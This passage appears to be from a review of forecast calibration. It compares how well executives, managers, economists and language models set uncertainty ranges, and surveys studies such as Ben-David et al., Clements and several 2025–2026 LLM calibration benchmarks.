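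The good calibration may be largely due to how Norway prepares its estimates. In 2000, the government introduced a quality assurance system for large investment projects. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) presents evidence from 96 projects that better estimation methods and outside review can significantly reduce cost overruns. The results from the 69 projects therefore don't show that a project manager working without such methods and review would state sound ranges.

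The same system could also make ranges less informative. If reviewers encourage every project to use similar methods and assumptions, the ranges may have similar relative widths. Managers can keep a risky project within its budget by cutting its scope, which would hide the risk from anyone who looks only at the final cost. The projects may also have been similar in risk, like the software tasks.

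A sample of 69 is large enough to make strong ranking ability unlikely, but it could miss weak ability. If the true correlation between width and error were 0.3, about three in ten samples of this size would show no significant result. Researchers may now be able to run a larger test, since *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) compares final costs with budgets for 111 Norwegian projects, but they would also need the range that the estimators gave for each project before it began.

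## Surveys of executives and economic forecasters

Few of the companies Jørgensen and colleagues examined had a usable record of their ranges. Survey organisers create such a record by asking hundreds of people the same questions every month or quarter and comparing the answers with what happened. Some surveys ask for a range, while others ask for a histogram, in which respondents divide 100% among bins, as in Haran and colleagues' method, or among scenarios of their own. A researcher can use a histogram to calculate how large an error the respondent should expect, then compare it with the actual error.

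With thousands of answers, researchers can detect weak ranking ability that they might miss with 47 software projects. Repeated answers from the same people also let them separate differences between forecasters from differences among one person's forecasts, which small samples mix together. A manager in a volatile industry may give wider ranges than one in a steady industry, yet be unable to tell which of their own forecasts is less reliable.

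### Finance chiefs and the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) uses a quarterly Duke University survey of US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. Between June 2001 and March 2011, the executives made 13,346 forecasts of the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They stated the return they expected and a range, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below the range and a 1-in-10 chance that it would be above it.

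The executives' 80% intervals for market returns contained the actual return only 36% of the time, even though the survey asked for each limit separately, which had raised hit rates in Soll and Klayman's experiments. The intervals were 14.5 percentage points wide on average. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns covered 42.2 points, and only about 3% of the executives gave a range that wide. Ben-David and colleagues found no significant relation between the executives' forecasts and the returns, so forecasting skill did not justify the narrower ranges.

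The executives lowered their bottom limits when markets became riskier, but not by enough. Their hit rate was 51% in quarters when the VIX, a measure of expected volatility based on option prices, was below its median, and 23% in quarters when it was above. Lawrence and Makridakis's students similarly reacted too weakly to noisy sales figures.

Differences in width between executives were less informative. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to surveys up to 2017. The median width was 18 points for intervals that contained the return and 9 points for those that missed. If executives had given wide ranges because their own forecasts were less reliable, the two figures should have been closer, as they were in the software projects. The comparison pools calm and turbulent years, so it is only suggestive. Width also seems to be partly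 a personal habit. Ben-David and colleagues measured the width of each executive's range relative to others in the same survey and found a correlation of 0.53 between one response and the next.

Boutros and colleagues found that executives widened their next interval by about 2 points after a miss, when matching the historical spread would have taken about 28. They widened it by 3 points after their first miss and not at all by their ninth. Those with the worst calibration in their early forecasts widened by only 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for those with the best. Boutros and colleagues explain this difference with a model in which forecasters update their beliefs about volatility. Someone who is already sure that returns vary little treats a large surprise as weak evidence against that belief, and so barely widens the next interval.

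### One crash, 280 misses

In the survey for the first quarter of 2008, 280 executives gave ranges for the return over the coming year. The financial crisis followed, and none of the ranges contained the actual return. A single event caused all of these misses, so they are not 280 separate pieces of evidence about judgment.

The standard error measures how much a result could vary by chance. If all 13,346 forecasts had been independent, the standard error of the 36% hit rate would be about 0.4 percentage points. Ben-David and colleagues put it at 7.8 points after allowing for the overlap between one-year periods that start a quarter apart. About 38 independent forecasts would give the same standard error, so the survey provides roughly as much information about the hit rate as one independent forecast per quarter.

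Even with that standard error, 36% is far below 80%, so the executives' ranges were clearly too narrow. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. Boutros and colleagues report that the hit rate fell to 24% in the surveys after mid-2011, and suggest that executives had become more miscalibrated. But those surveys cover only about seven years of returns, and a few surprising years could have lowered the hit rate even if executives set their ranges the same way as before.

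Adding respondents doesn't make the evidence more independent, and surveying another country may help only partly. Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki found a hit rate of 36% for Japanese chief executives between 2000 and 2011, but the crisis hit Japanese shares too. Researchers get more independent evidence by asking managers about their own firms, whose sales don't all rise and fall together.

### US managers and their own sales

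The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty, which *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) describes. Managers give five possible figures for their own firm's sales growth over the next four quarters, from lowest to highest, and a probability for each. In *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, Barrero (2019) compared answers from October 2014 to May 2019 with the growth that followed.

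The managers' probabilities implied an average error of 3.5 percentage points, but their actual average error was 18.3 points. If beliefs and errors both followed normal curves, 90% intervals based on these answers would contain only about 25% of outcomes. Forecasts were 1.4 points too low on average, so general optimism can't explain the gap. A few disasters can't explain it either, because managers also greatly understated the chance of missing by 10 to 20 points. A shared shock is an unlikely cause because the period had no recession.

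Yet managers who stated more uncertainty did make larger errors. Barrero found a gap of about 15 points between stated and actual error at every level of stated uncertainty. The table illustrates the effect of a constant gap of that size.

| Average error implied by the manager's answer | Actual average error | Actual divided by implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 17 points | 8.5 |
| 5 points | 20 points | 4 |
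| 10 points | 25 points | 2.5 |

The manager in the bottom row states five times as much uncertainty as the one in the top row, but makes errors only about 1.5 times as large. To get sound ranges from these managers, a reader would therefore have to add a fixed amount to their stated uncertainty instead of multiplying it.

Barrero's results are some of the best evidence for the common claim that practitioners can tell which of their forecasts are more uncertain but badly misjudge how uncertain they are. But Barrero grouped forecasts with similar stated uncertainty and averaged their errors, which removes most of the noise. Stated uncertainty can track these averages clearly even if it correlates only weakly with the errors of individual forecasts. The main comparison also pools different firms, so managers may only have known whether their business was volatile.

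Some of the errors came from ranges centered on the wrong forecast. For each extra percentage point of recent sales growth, managers overestimated the following year's growth by about 0.2 points. A manager whose sales had just risen by 10% needed a lower forecast as well as a wider range.

### German manufacturers

A German survey shows in more detail how individual managers' ranges change over time. Every quarter since 2013, the ifo Institute in Munich has asked manufacturers for their expected sales growth and for their growth in the best and worst possible cases. *Uncertainty and Change* (Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues, 2021; revised October 2025) analyses 8,889 answers from 1,005 firms between 2013 and 2019. The respondents are mostly top managers, and in a special survey 80% said they drew on figures from their firm's regular planning.

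Half of the outcomes fell outside the range, about a quarter above the best case and a quarter below the worst. The ranges had no stated probability, so strictly speaking they can't be miscalibrated, but sales growth exceeded the "best possible" figure too often for that label to be accurate.

Bachmann and colleagues interpret the ranges more charitably, suggesting that managers choose a few scenarios to prepare for and want the outcome to be close to one of them. In their model, the loss from being unprepared is the squared distance from the outcome to the nearest scenario. If outcomes follow a normal curve and managers choose two scenarios, the best positions are 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and about 58% of outcomes would fall between them. If they add a third scenario in the middle, the best positions for the outer two are 1.22 standard deviations from the mean,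 and about 78% of outcomes would fall between those. The ranges therefore look nearly sensible for managers who plan for two scenarios, but too narrow for those who plan for three. In either case, the width should be proportional to the standard deviation, so it can still show which forecasts are riskier.

#### Differences between firms

Managers of volatile firms gave much wider ranges, averaging about 18 percentage points in the quarter of firms with the most volatile sales and 7 points in the quarter with the steadiest. Volatility explained about a quarter of the variation in width, a correlation of about 0.5, and the relationship with the size of forecast errors was very similar. The 0.5 correlation is roughly twice the one in Jørgensen's field trial, though averaging several forecasts for each firm removes noise that his single projects contained.

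Shocks that hit many firms at once hardly affect this result. Differences between quarters explain only about 1% of the variation in sales growth, or 7% if those differences can vary by industry.

But width also depended on firm size and growth. Firms with at least 250 employees gave ranges about 5 points narrower than firms with fewer than ten, even when their sales were equally volatile and followed similar trends. Shrinking firms gave ranges about 2 points wider than stable firms with the same volatility. Fast-growing firms did not give wider ranges, although an earlier version by Bachmann and colleagues (2024) found that their errors were 2.5 points larger than those of firms with ordinary growth. A bank comparing two borrowers' ranges could therefore mistake a large or fast-growing firm's confidence for a safer forecast.

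#### Changes within a firm

The common claim is about practitioners' own predictions, so changes in one manager's ranges test it more directly. Managers gave wider ranges after quarters of unusually high or low growth. The next range was about 2 points wider when growth was 10 points below the firm's average, and about 1 point wider when it was 10 points above.

Forecast errors were somewhat larger after unusually bad quarters, but not after unusually good ones. Managers therefore became less certain after a very good quarter, but no less accurate. The 2024 version, which used 14 quarterly surveys, concluded that stated uncertainty closely followed volatility from quarter to quarter. The 2025 revision uses 27 surveys and rejects that conclusion.

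Bachmann and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar results make managers doubt their information. A manager who expects growth near zero and sees 20% may wonder whether that figure helps predict the next quarter, and so remain unsure even if sales are no more volatile than before. Unlike the participants in Soll and colleagues' experiments, these managers did respond to unfamiliar conditions, but their response only partly predicted the errors that followed.

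### Economists at different horizons

Professional economists have more practice at stating probabilities than most managers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968. Respondents give point forecasts and histograms of annual output growth and inflation for the current year and the next. They therefore forecast each year's figure eight times, once a quarter, ending in the final quarter of that year.

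In *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, Clements (2012) compared economists' histograms with their forecast errors from 1983 to 2010. The table gives the average standard deviations of the histograms and of the errors, and the hit rate of 90% intervals that Clements built from the histograms and centred on the point forecasts.

| Quarters ahead | Output growth: stated / actual | Output growth: hit rate | Inflation: stated / actual | Inflation: hit rate |
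|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 / 1.66 | 61% | 0.85 / 0.86 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.88 / 1.23 | 64% | 0.78 / 0.67 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 77% | 0.73 / 0.53 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.76 / 0.57 | 90% | 0.70 / 0.37 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.46 / 0.30 | 95% | 0.48 / 0.22 | 96% |

The economists were overconfident when forecasting more than a year ahead and underconfident as the end of the year approached. Their 50% intervals for inflation one quarter ahead contained the outcome 90% of the time.

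That last figure depends on where the interval is centred. When Clements centred the same intervals on the averages of the histograms, they contained the outcome 53% of the time, which is almost exactly right. The economists' point forecasts were more accurate than the histograms they gave with them. Like Peterson and Pitz's participants, the economists don't seem to have taken both answers from a single distribution.

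#### Why the last quarters are easy

The economists may have underestimated how quickly an annual figure becomes predictable. Annual growth is the growth in average output from one year to the next. Clements approximates it as a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, from the second quarter of the earlier year to the fourth quarter of the later one, with weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼.

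If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the remaining variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights for the quarters still unknown. That sum is 2.75 two years ahead, when all seven quarters are unknown, and 0.0625 in the final survey, when only the last quarter is unknown. The standard deviation should therefore fall to about 15% of its starting value. The economists' actual errors fell to 18% for output growth and 26% for inflation, but the uncertainty they stated fell only to 46% and 57%.

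The forecasters were rightly less certain about more distant forecasts. But their intervals for output growth were too narrow at long range and too wide at short range, so multiplying them all by the same number wouldn't correct them.

The financial crisis also explains most of the long-range overconfidence about output. Excluding the surveys from 2007 onward reduces the standard deviation of errors in the average two-year-ahead forecast from 1.60 to 1.21, while the stated standard deviation stays close to 1. It is hard to judge from only 28 annual outcomes whether economists should have given such a severe recession more weight, however many people forecast each outcome. Excluding those surveys does not remove the underconfidence at short horizons.

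#### Whether the more certain economists were better

Clements also ranked 23 economists by the uncertainty in their histograms and by the size of their errors, after adjusting for some having forecast in easier years. If the more certain economists were more accurate, the two rankings should be positively correlated. Across the eight horizons, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.37 for output growth and from −0.51 to 0.13 for inflation. At the longer horizons for inflation, the economists who expressed more uncertainty tended to be more accurate.

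With only 23 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant less than three times in ten, so weak ability could have gone unnoticed. But Clements found real differences in skill in a later paper, *Are Some Forecasters’ Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?* (2020). He compared economists' records with those of imaginary forecasters whose scores he drew at random from the real ones. For point forecasts up to a year ahead, the economist a quarter of the way down the accuracy ranking did better than luck would explain in seven of eight comparisons.

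These correlations compare one economist with another. An economist could know which of their own forecasts were less reliable and still give narrower histograms than a more accurate but more cautious colleague. Past errors are therefore a better guide than stated certainty when choosing whose forecast to trust.

#### Round probabilities

Forecasters in the Philadelphia survey also give the probability that US output will fall in a given quarter. Clements (2021) found in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters* that more than half of the answers for the current quarter were multiples of 10%. Precise answers tended to be more accurate in Welsh and colleagues' memory experiment, so a listener might similarly take "30%" to signal more doubt than "27%".

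That inference would be unreliable for these economists. Clements found little evidence that they rounded more when their histograms showed more uncertainty, although a model that divided respondents into more and less certain types gave some support for a link. Economists who rounded more gave less accurate probabilities, but his simulations suggest that the rounding itself had only a minor effect on accuracy.

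A standard way to score a probability forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is 27%, a forecast of 27% has an expected score of 0.197, and rounding it to 30% adds the square of 0.03, or 0.0009. Rounding to the nearest 10% changes a forecast by at most 5 percentage points, which adds 0.0025. Frequent rounding may help identify a weaker forecaster, but asking that forecaster for more precise numbers would do little to improve the forecasts.

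## Tests of language models on the same two questions

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer in any format that psychologists have tried on people, so researchers can repeat the human experiments on thousands of questions at little cost. Fear of looking incompetent can't explain a model's narrow ranges, because a model has no job to protect, but training may still favour answers that sound sure.

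### Ranges for rough estimates

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, October 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is an exponent of ten, so the answer for the pennies is 13, meaning 10¹³, or ten trillion. The model gives the lowest and highest exponents for an interval at a stated confidence level.

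The main models were small and cheap: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference to the hit rate. GPT-4o mini's was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%, much like the programming students who gave the same range at every confidence level. Some of the misses may be due to errors in the answer key, because the official answers are estimates too.

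#### The interval score

Epstein and colleagues scored each interval with a rule that penalizes both width and misses:

score = (*U* − *L*) + (2/α) × miss

Here *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest powers of ten, and α is the probability left outside the interval, such as 0.1 for a 90% interval. The miss is the distance from the answer to the nearer limit, or zero if the answer is inside the interval. Lower scores are better.

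If a model gives a 90% interval of 10¹⁰ to 10¹² pennies and the answer is 10¹³, the interval is 2 powers of ten wide and misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 20 × 1 = 22. An interval of 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ contains the answer and scores 5. If these were 99% intervals, each power of ten missed would add 200 points instead of 20, so the first would score 202 and the second would still score 5. The 90% rule is the same as the penalty of 20 points per hour described earlier for companies, and the best strategy is again to state a sound interval.

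GPT-4o mini's 99% intervals had an average score of 238. Since 36% of them missed the true answer, those misses must have been off by an average of a little over three powers of ten, a factor of more than 1,000. A few enormous misses could account for much of that average, because the test allowed answers as large as 10¹⁰⁰.

#### The perception tunnel

To explain the flat hit rates, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model uses only part of the distribution that its knowledge supports, as if looking through a tunnel. Suppose the full distribution is well calibrated, but each answer uses a random slice containing 65% of the probability. A 99% interval for that slice covers 99% of 65%, or about 64% of the full distribution, and a 90% interval covers about 59%. The hit rate can't rise above 65% at any requested confidence level. Naive sampling also leaves out the extremes, but because it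 relies on a small number of remembered cases.

Epstein and colleagues presented the tunnel as an assumption and did not test it directly. A model that gave the same range at every confidence level would produce nearly the same results. The two explanations differ at lower confidence levels. For 50% intervals, the tunnel predicts a hit rate of about 33% and a fixed range predicts about 65%, but FermiEval has no levels below 90%.

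Another result suggests that a better distribution was available. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned to different powers of ten, much as Haran and colleagues built them from the probabilities people assigned to bins. These intervals had hit rates of 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. Although the hit rates improved, the average score at the 90% level worsened from 28 to 33.

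### Resizing ranges with past errors

A statistical method called conformal prediction can correct intervals without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues took 500 questions with known answers and measured how far each answer fell outside its interval, using negative distances for answers inside it. They sorted the distances from smallest to largest. For 99% intervals, they moved both ends of every new interval outward by the 496th distance. If that distance were two powers of ten, an interval of 10¹⁰ to 10¹² would become 10⁸ to 10¹⁴.

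The corrected intervals will contain at least 99% of answers on average if the new questions are like the old ones. In FermiEval, the correction brought hit rates close to the stated levels and reduced the average score of 99% intervals by 59%. But GPT-4o mini's corrected intervals still scored 109. If about 1% of answers still fell outside them, either the intervals spanned tens of orders of magnitude or the misses were that large.

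This correction widens every interval by the same amount, so their order by width doesn't change. Their relative widths do change. For example, a correction of 2 at each end widens intervals of one and three powers of ten to five and seven.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026) used a version that multiplies widths instead. The researchers asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for population statistics such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The wording may have contributed to these low rates, because some questions asked for a "95% confidence interval". In statistics, that term usually describes a survey's sampling error, which can be tiny even when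 a model's estimate is poor.

Hobor and colleagues divided each past error by the width of its interval, then multiplied the widths by a high percentile of the results. Within a group of questions, this preserves the order and proportions of the widths. But they calculated a separate multiplier for each dataset, so a health question could overtake a personality question in the ranking. Because the order within a group stays the same, the adjustment cannot help a planner identify the less reliable forecasts in that group unless the original widths already did.

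### Forecasts of future quantities

These tests used facts that someone already knew. In *QuantSightBench* (April 2026), Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models for 90% intervals around 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025. The outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after each model's training data ended. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles.

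Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest hit rate, 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. Hit rates were lower for larger outcomes. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that people have a similar difficulty with large numbers.

Qin and Andriushchenko tested some models at several confidence levels. Unlike the models in FermiEval, these widened their intervals when asked for more certainty, but not by enough. Leaving out the confidence level made the intervals worse, lowering GPT-5.4's hit rate from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's hit rate from 65% to 73% but did little for GPT-5.1's. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning.

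#### Whether the widths ranked the forecasts

In every model that Qin and Andriushchenko tested, wider intervals went with larger errors. But the researchers divided both the widths and the errors by the actual outcome, which can create this pattern even if a model can't rank its forecasts by reliability. Suppose a model forecasts 100 for each of two quantities, with an interval of 80 to 120. If the first turns out to be 100, its relative width is 0.4 and its relative error is zero. If the second turns out to be 20, its relative width is 2 and its relative error is 4. The second forecast has the larger relative width and error even though the model gave the same interval for both. Dividing the widths by the point forecast, as Jørgensen and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

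The number of searches may have been a more useful sign of which intervals to distrust, whatever their width. Across all the models, hit rates fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five, probably because models searched longer on harder questions.

In *OpenEstimate* (October 2025), Renda, Ross and colleagues had language models, including o4-mini, give a whole distribution for each of 178 statistics. The models' ability to rank their estimates by reliability was mixed. They tended to express more uncertainty where their errors were larger on health questions, but not reliably on questions about pay or company finance. This relationship depended more on the subject than on the model.

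#### Replaying the future

A single surprise can ruin many forecasts at once, as the 2008 crash did for the finance executives. Lee, Merrill and colleagues avoided this in *ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026) by using simulated worlds. They paused eight games of FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game, and continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. The replays show how widely each outcome varies.

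Twenty-four models were given a written report on each paused game and asked for percentiles of quantities such as the number of cities a civilization would have. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain 90% of outcomes, but it contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model.

Many of these ranges were too low, and perhaps also too narrow. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but 150 turns ahead they did so 56% of the time. Most of the quantities grew strongly after the pause, and a simple rule that added the growth seen in other games, which the models had not seen, beat every model. But the models made the same error with US measles records from 1928 to 1962, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

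Lee and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about the same games, including whether a quantity would reach a given level. This format is close to interval evaluation, which made people much less overconfident, but the models still did poorly because it can't supply the knowledge they lack of how the game develops. On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, every model's probabilities were too low on average, and none did better than a rule based on how often similar events happened in other games.

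Not all the errors looked like overprecision. In a city simulator, the models gave rare events average probabilities of 5% to 30%, when the true average was 1.5%. Lee and colleagues also cite a July 2026 report from their own organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, that models had likely matched superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) on its ForecastBench test. Models can therefore forecast events well and still give poor ranges for quantities, though the two tests used different questions.

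### Confidence in a point estimate

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues asked models how confident they were that a guess was within a stated margin. Without a margin, being "70% sure of 1,000 hours" is ambiguous. Their test, LifeEval, gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers can check the model's answers without waiting for actual deaths.

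With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being that close. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues also gave the eleven models trivia, logic and reading questions. Across all the question sets, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct, and they were most overconfident on difficult sets.

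This pattern arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Claude Haiku 3 was an extreme case, as its confidence in LifeEval averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, judged the accuracy of their estimates much better. Their confidence averaged 53.5%, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being close enough. The other six models guessed nearly as well, at 52.8%, but their confidence averaged 66.5%.

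The reasoning models' confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.26 from Jørgensen's field trial. LifeEval compares confidence with a known probability, so luck can't weaken the correlation. Much of the ranking is also easy, because a guess is clearly more likely to be within 20 years of the correct answer than within one. Ranking is harder for a planner who applies the same margin to every project.

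### Whether right answers get higher confidence

The usual measure of ranking for right-or-wrong answers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than random ratings.

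Suppose a model gives three right answers ratings of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers ratings of 70 and 50. These answers form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every rating would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (May 2026) reports AUROC for 33 models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.81, Opus 4.7 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, so being newer or generally capable did not necessarily make a model better at ranking its answers.

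The measure becomes less useful as models make fewer mistakes. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (August 2026) gives GPT-5 a score of 0.92, but GPT-5 made only about six errors on 108 questions. GPT-5.5 made none, so there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

Scores also depend on when the model is asked for its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (October 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50 on mathematics when it rated its confidence before solving the problems and 0.79 when it rated it afterwards.

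Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, in *Beyond Confidence* (May 2026), suggest asking models about something other than their confidence. Twelve models completed 38 kinds of task and then rated their effort, ability and other qualities from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort or ability often separated right from wrong answers better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by about 0.10 for commercial models and 0.08 for open ones. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the best of seven ratings for each model after seeing the results.

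#### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, in *Confidence Bench* (July 2026), tested 15 models, counting three reasoning settings of GPT-5 separately. Their 200 private multiple-choice questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. They used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

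ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy and ranking. One way to reduce the effect of accuracy is to calculate the score a model would have had if it had attached its overall accuracy to every answer. A model that is right 76% of the time and always says "76%" is perfectly calibrated, ranks nothing, and scores 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Improvement |
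|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, had the same Brier score. Gemini was right more often, while varying its confidence improved Opus's score about twice as much as it improved Gemini's. The volunteer's score improved the most from varying confidence. Flash-Lite's score would have been far better if it had given 55% as its confidence every time.

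Part of the improvement comes from distinguishing between kinds of question. A model that assigns 25% confidence to every unknowable fact and 95% to every sum will do well, even though it gives the sums it got wrong the same confidence as those it got right. As with the margins in LifeEval, the mix of questions makes ranking easier than it would be among similar software projects.

Calibration scores alone can hide such differences. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compares three ways of measuring a model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about four percentage points for all three, but a measure based on consensus separated right from wrong answers more than twice as well as the model's stated confidence, as measured by a standard breakdown of the Brier score.

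### How closely models resemble people

Several of these findings resemble results from experiments on people, but most of the tests had no human participants. Michael and colleagues compare the models' overconfidence on hard questions with earlier studies of people. They also note that the models, like people, often rounded their confidence. The six models without extended reasoning gave multiples of 5% in 91% of their answers, and the reasoning models did so in 61%. These similarities may have different causes in models and people. Michael and colleagues suggest that if users prefer confident answers, training on their ratings could make models state more confidence than they should. That would resemble the pressure on software developers to give narrow ranges.

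ConfidenceBench compares models directly with only one person, a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (May 2025) describes a larger comparison, in which online participants and models answered questions from the same pool. People and models were about equally overconfident when they were completely sure of an answer. When they were less sure, people were less overconfident, but models were not. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (June 2025) also concludes that models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did. The tests in both papers predate most or all of the reasoning models that did well on LifeEval, so the gap may have narrowed.

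A model's confidence in an answer also depends on where the answer came from. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), researchers asked models for their confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right, so the four figures should have added up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and between 198% and 315% when it appeared as the model's own. People were also less overconfident when they judged ranges that someone else had produced, but those experiments used ranges for quantities, not multiple-choice answers.
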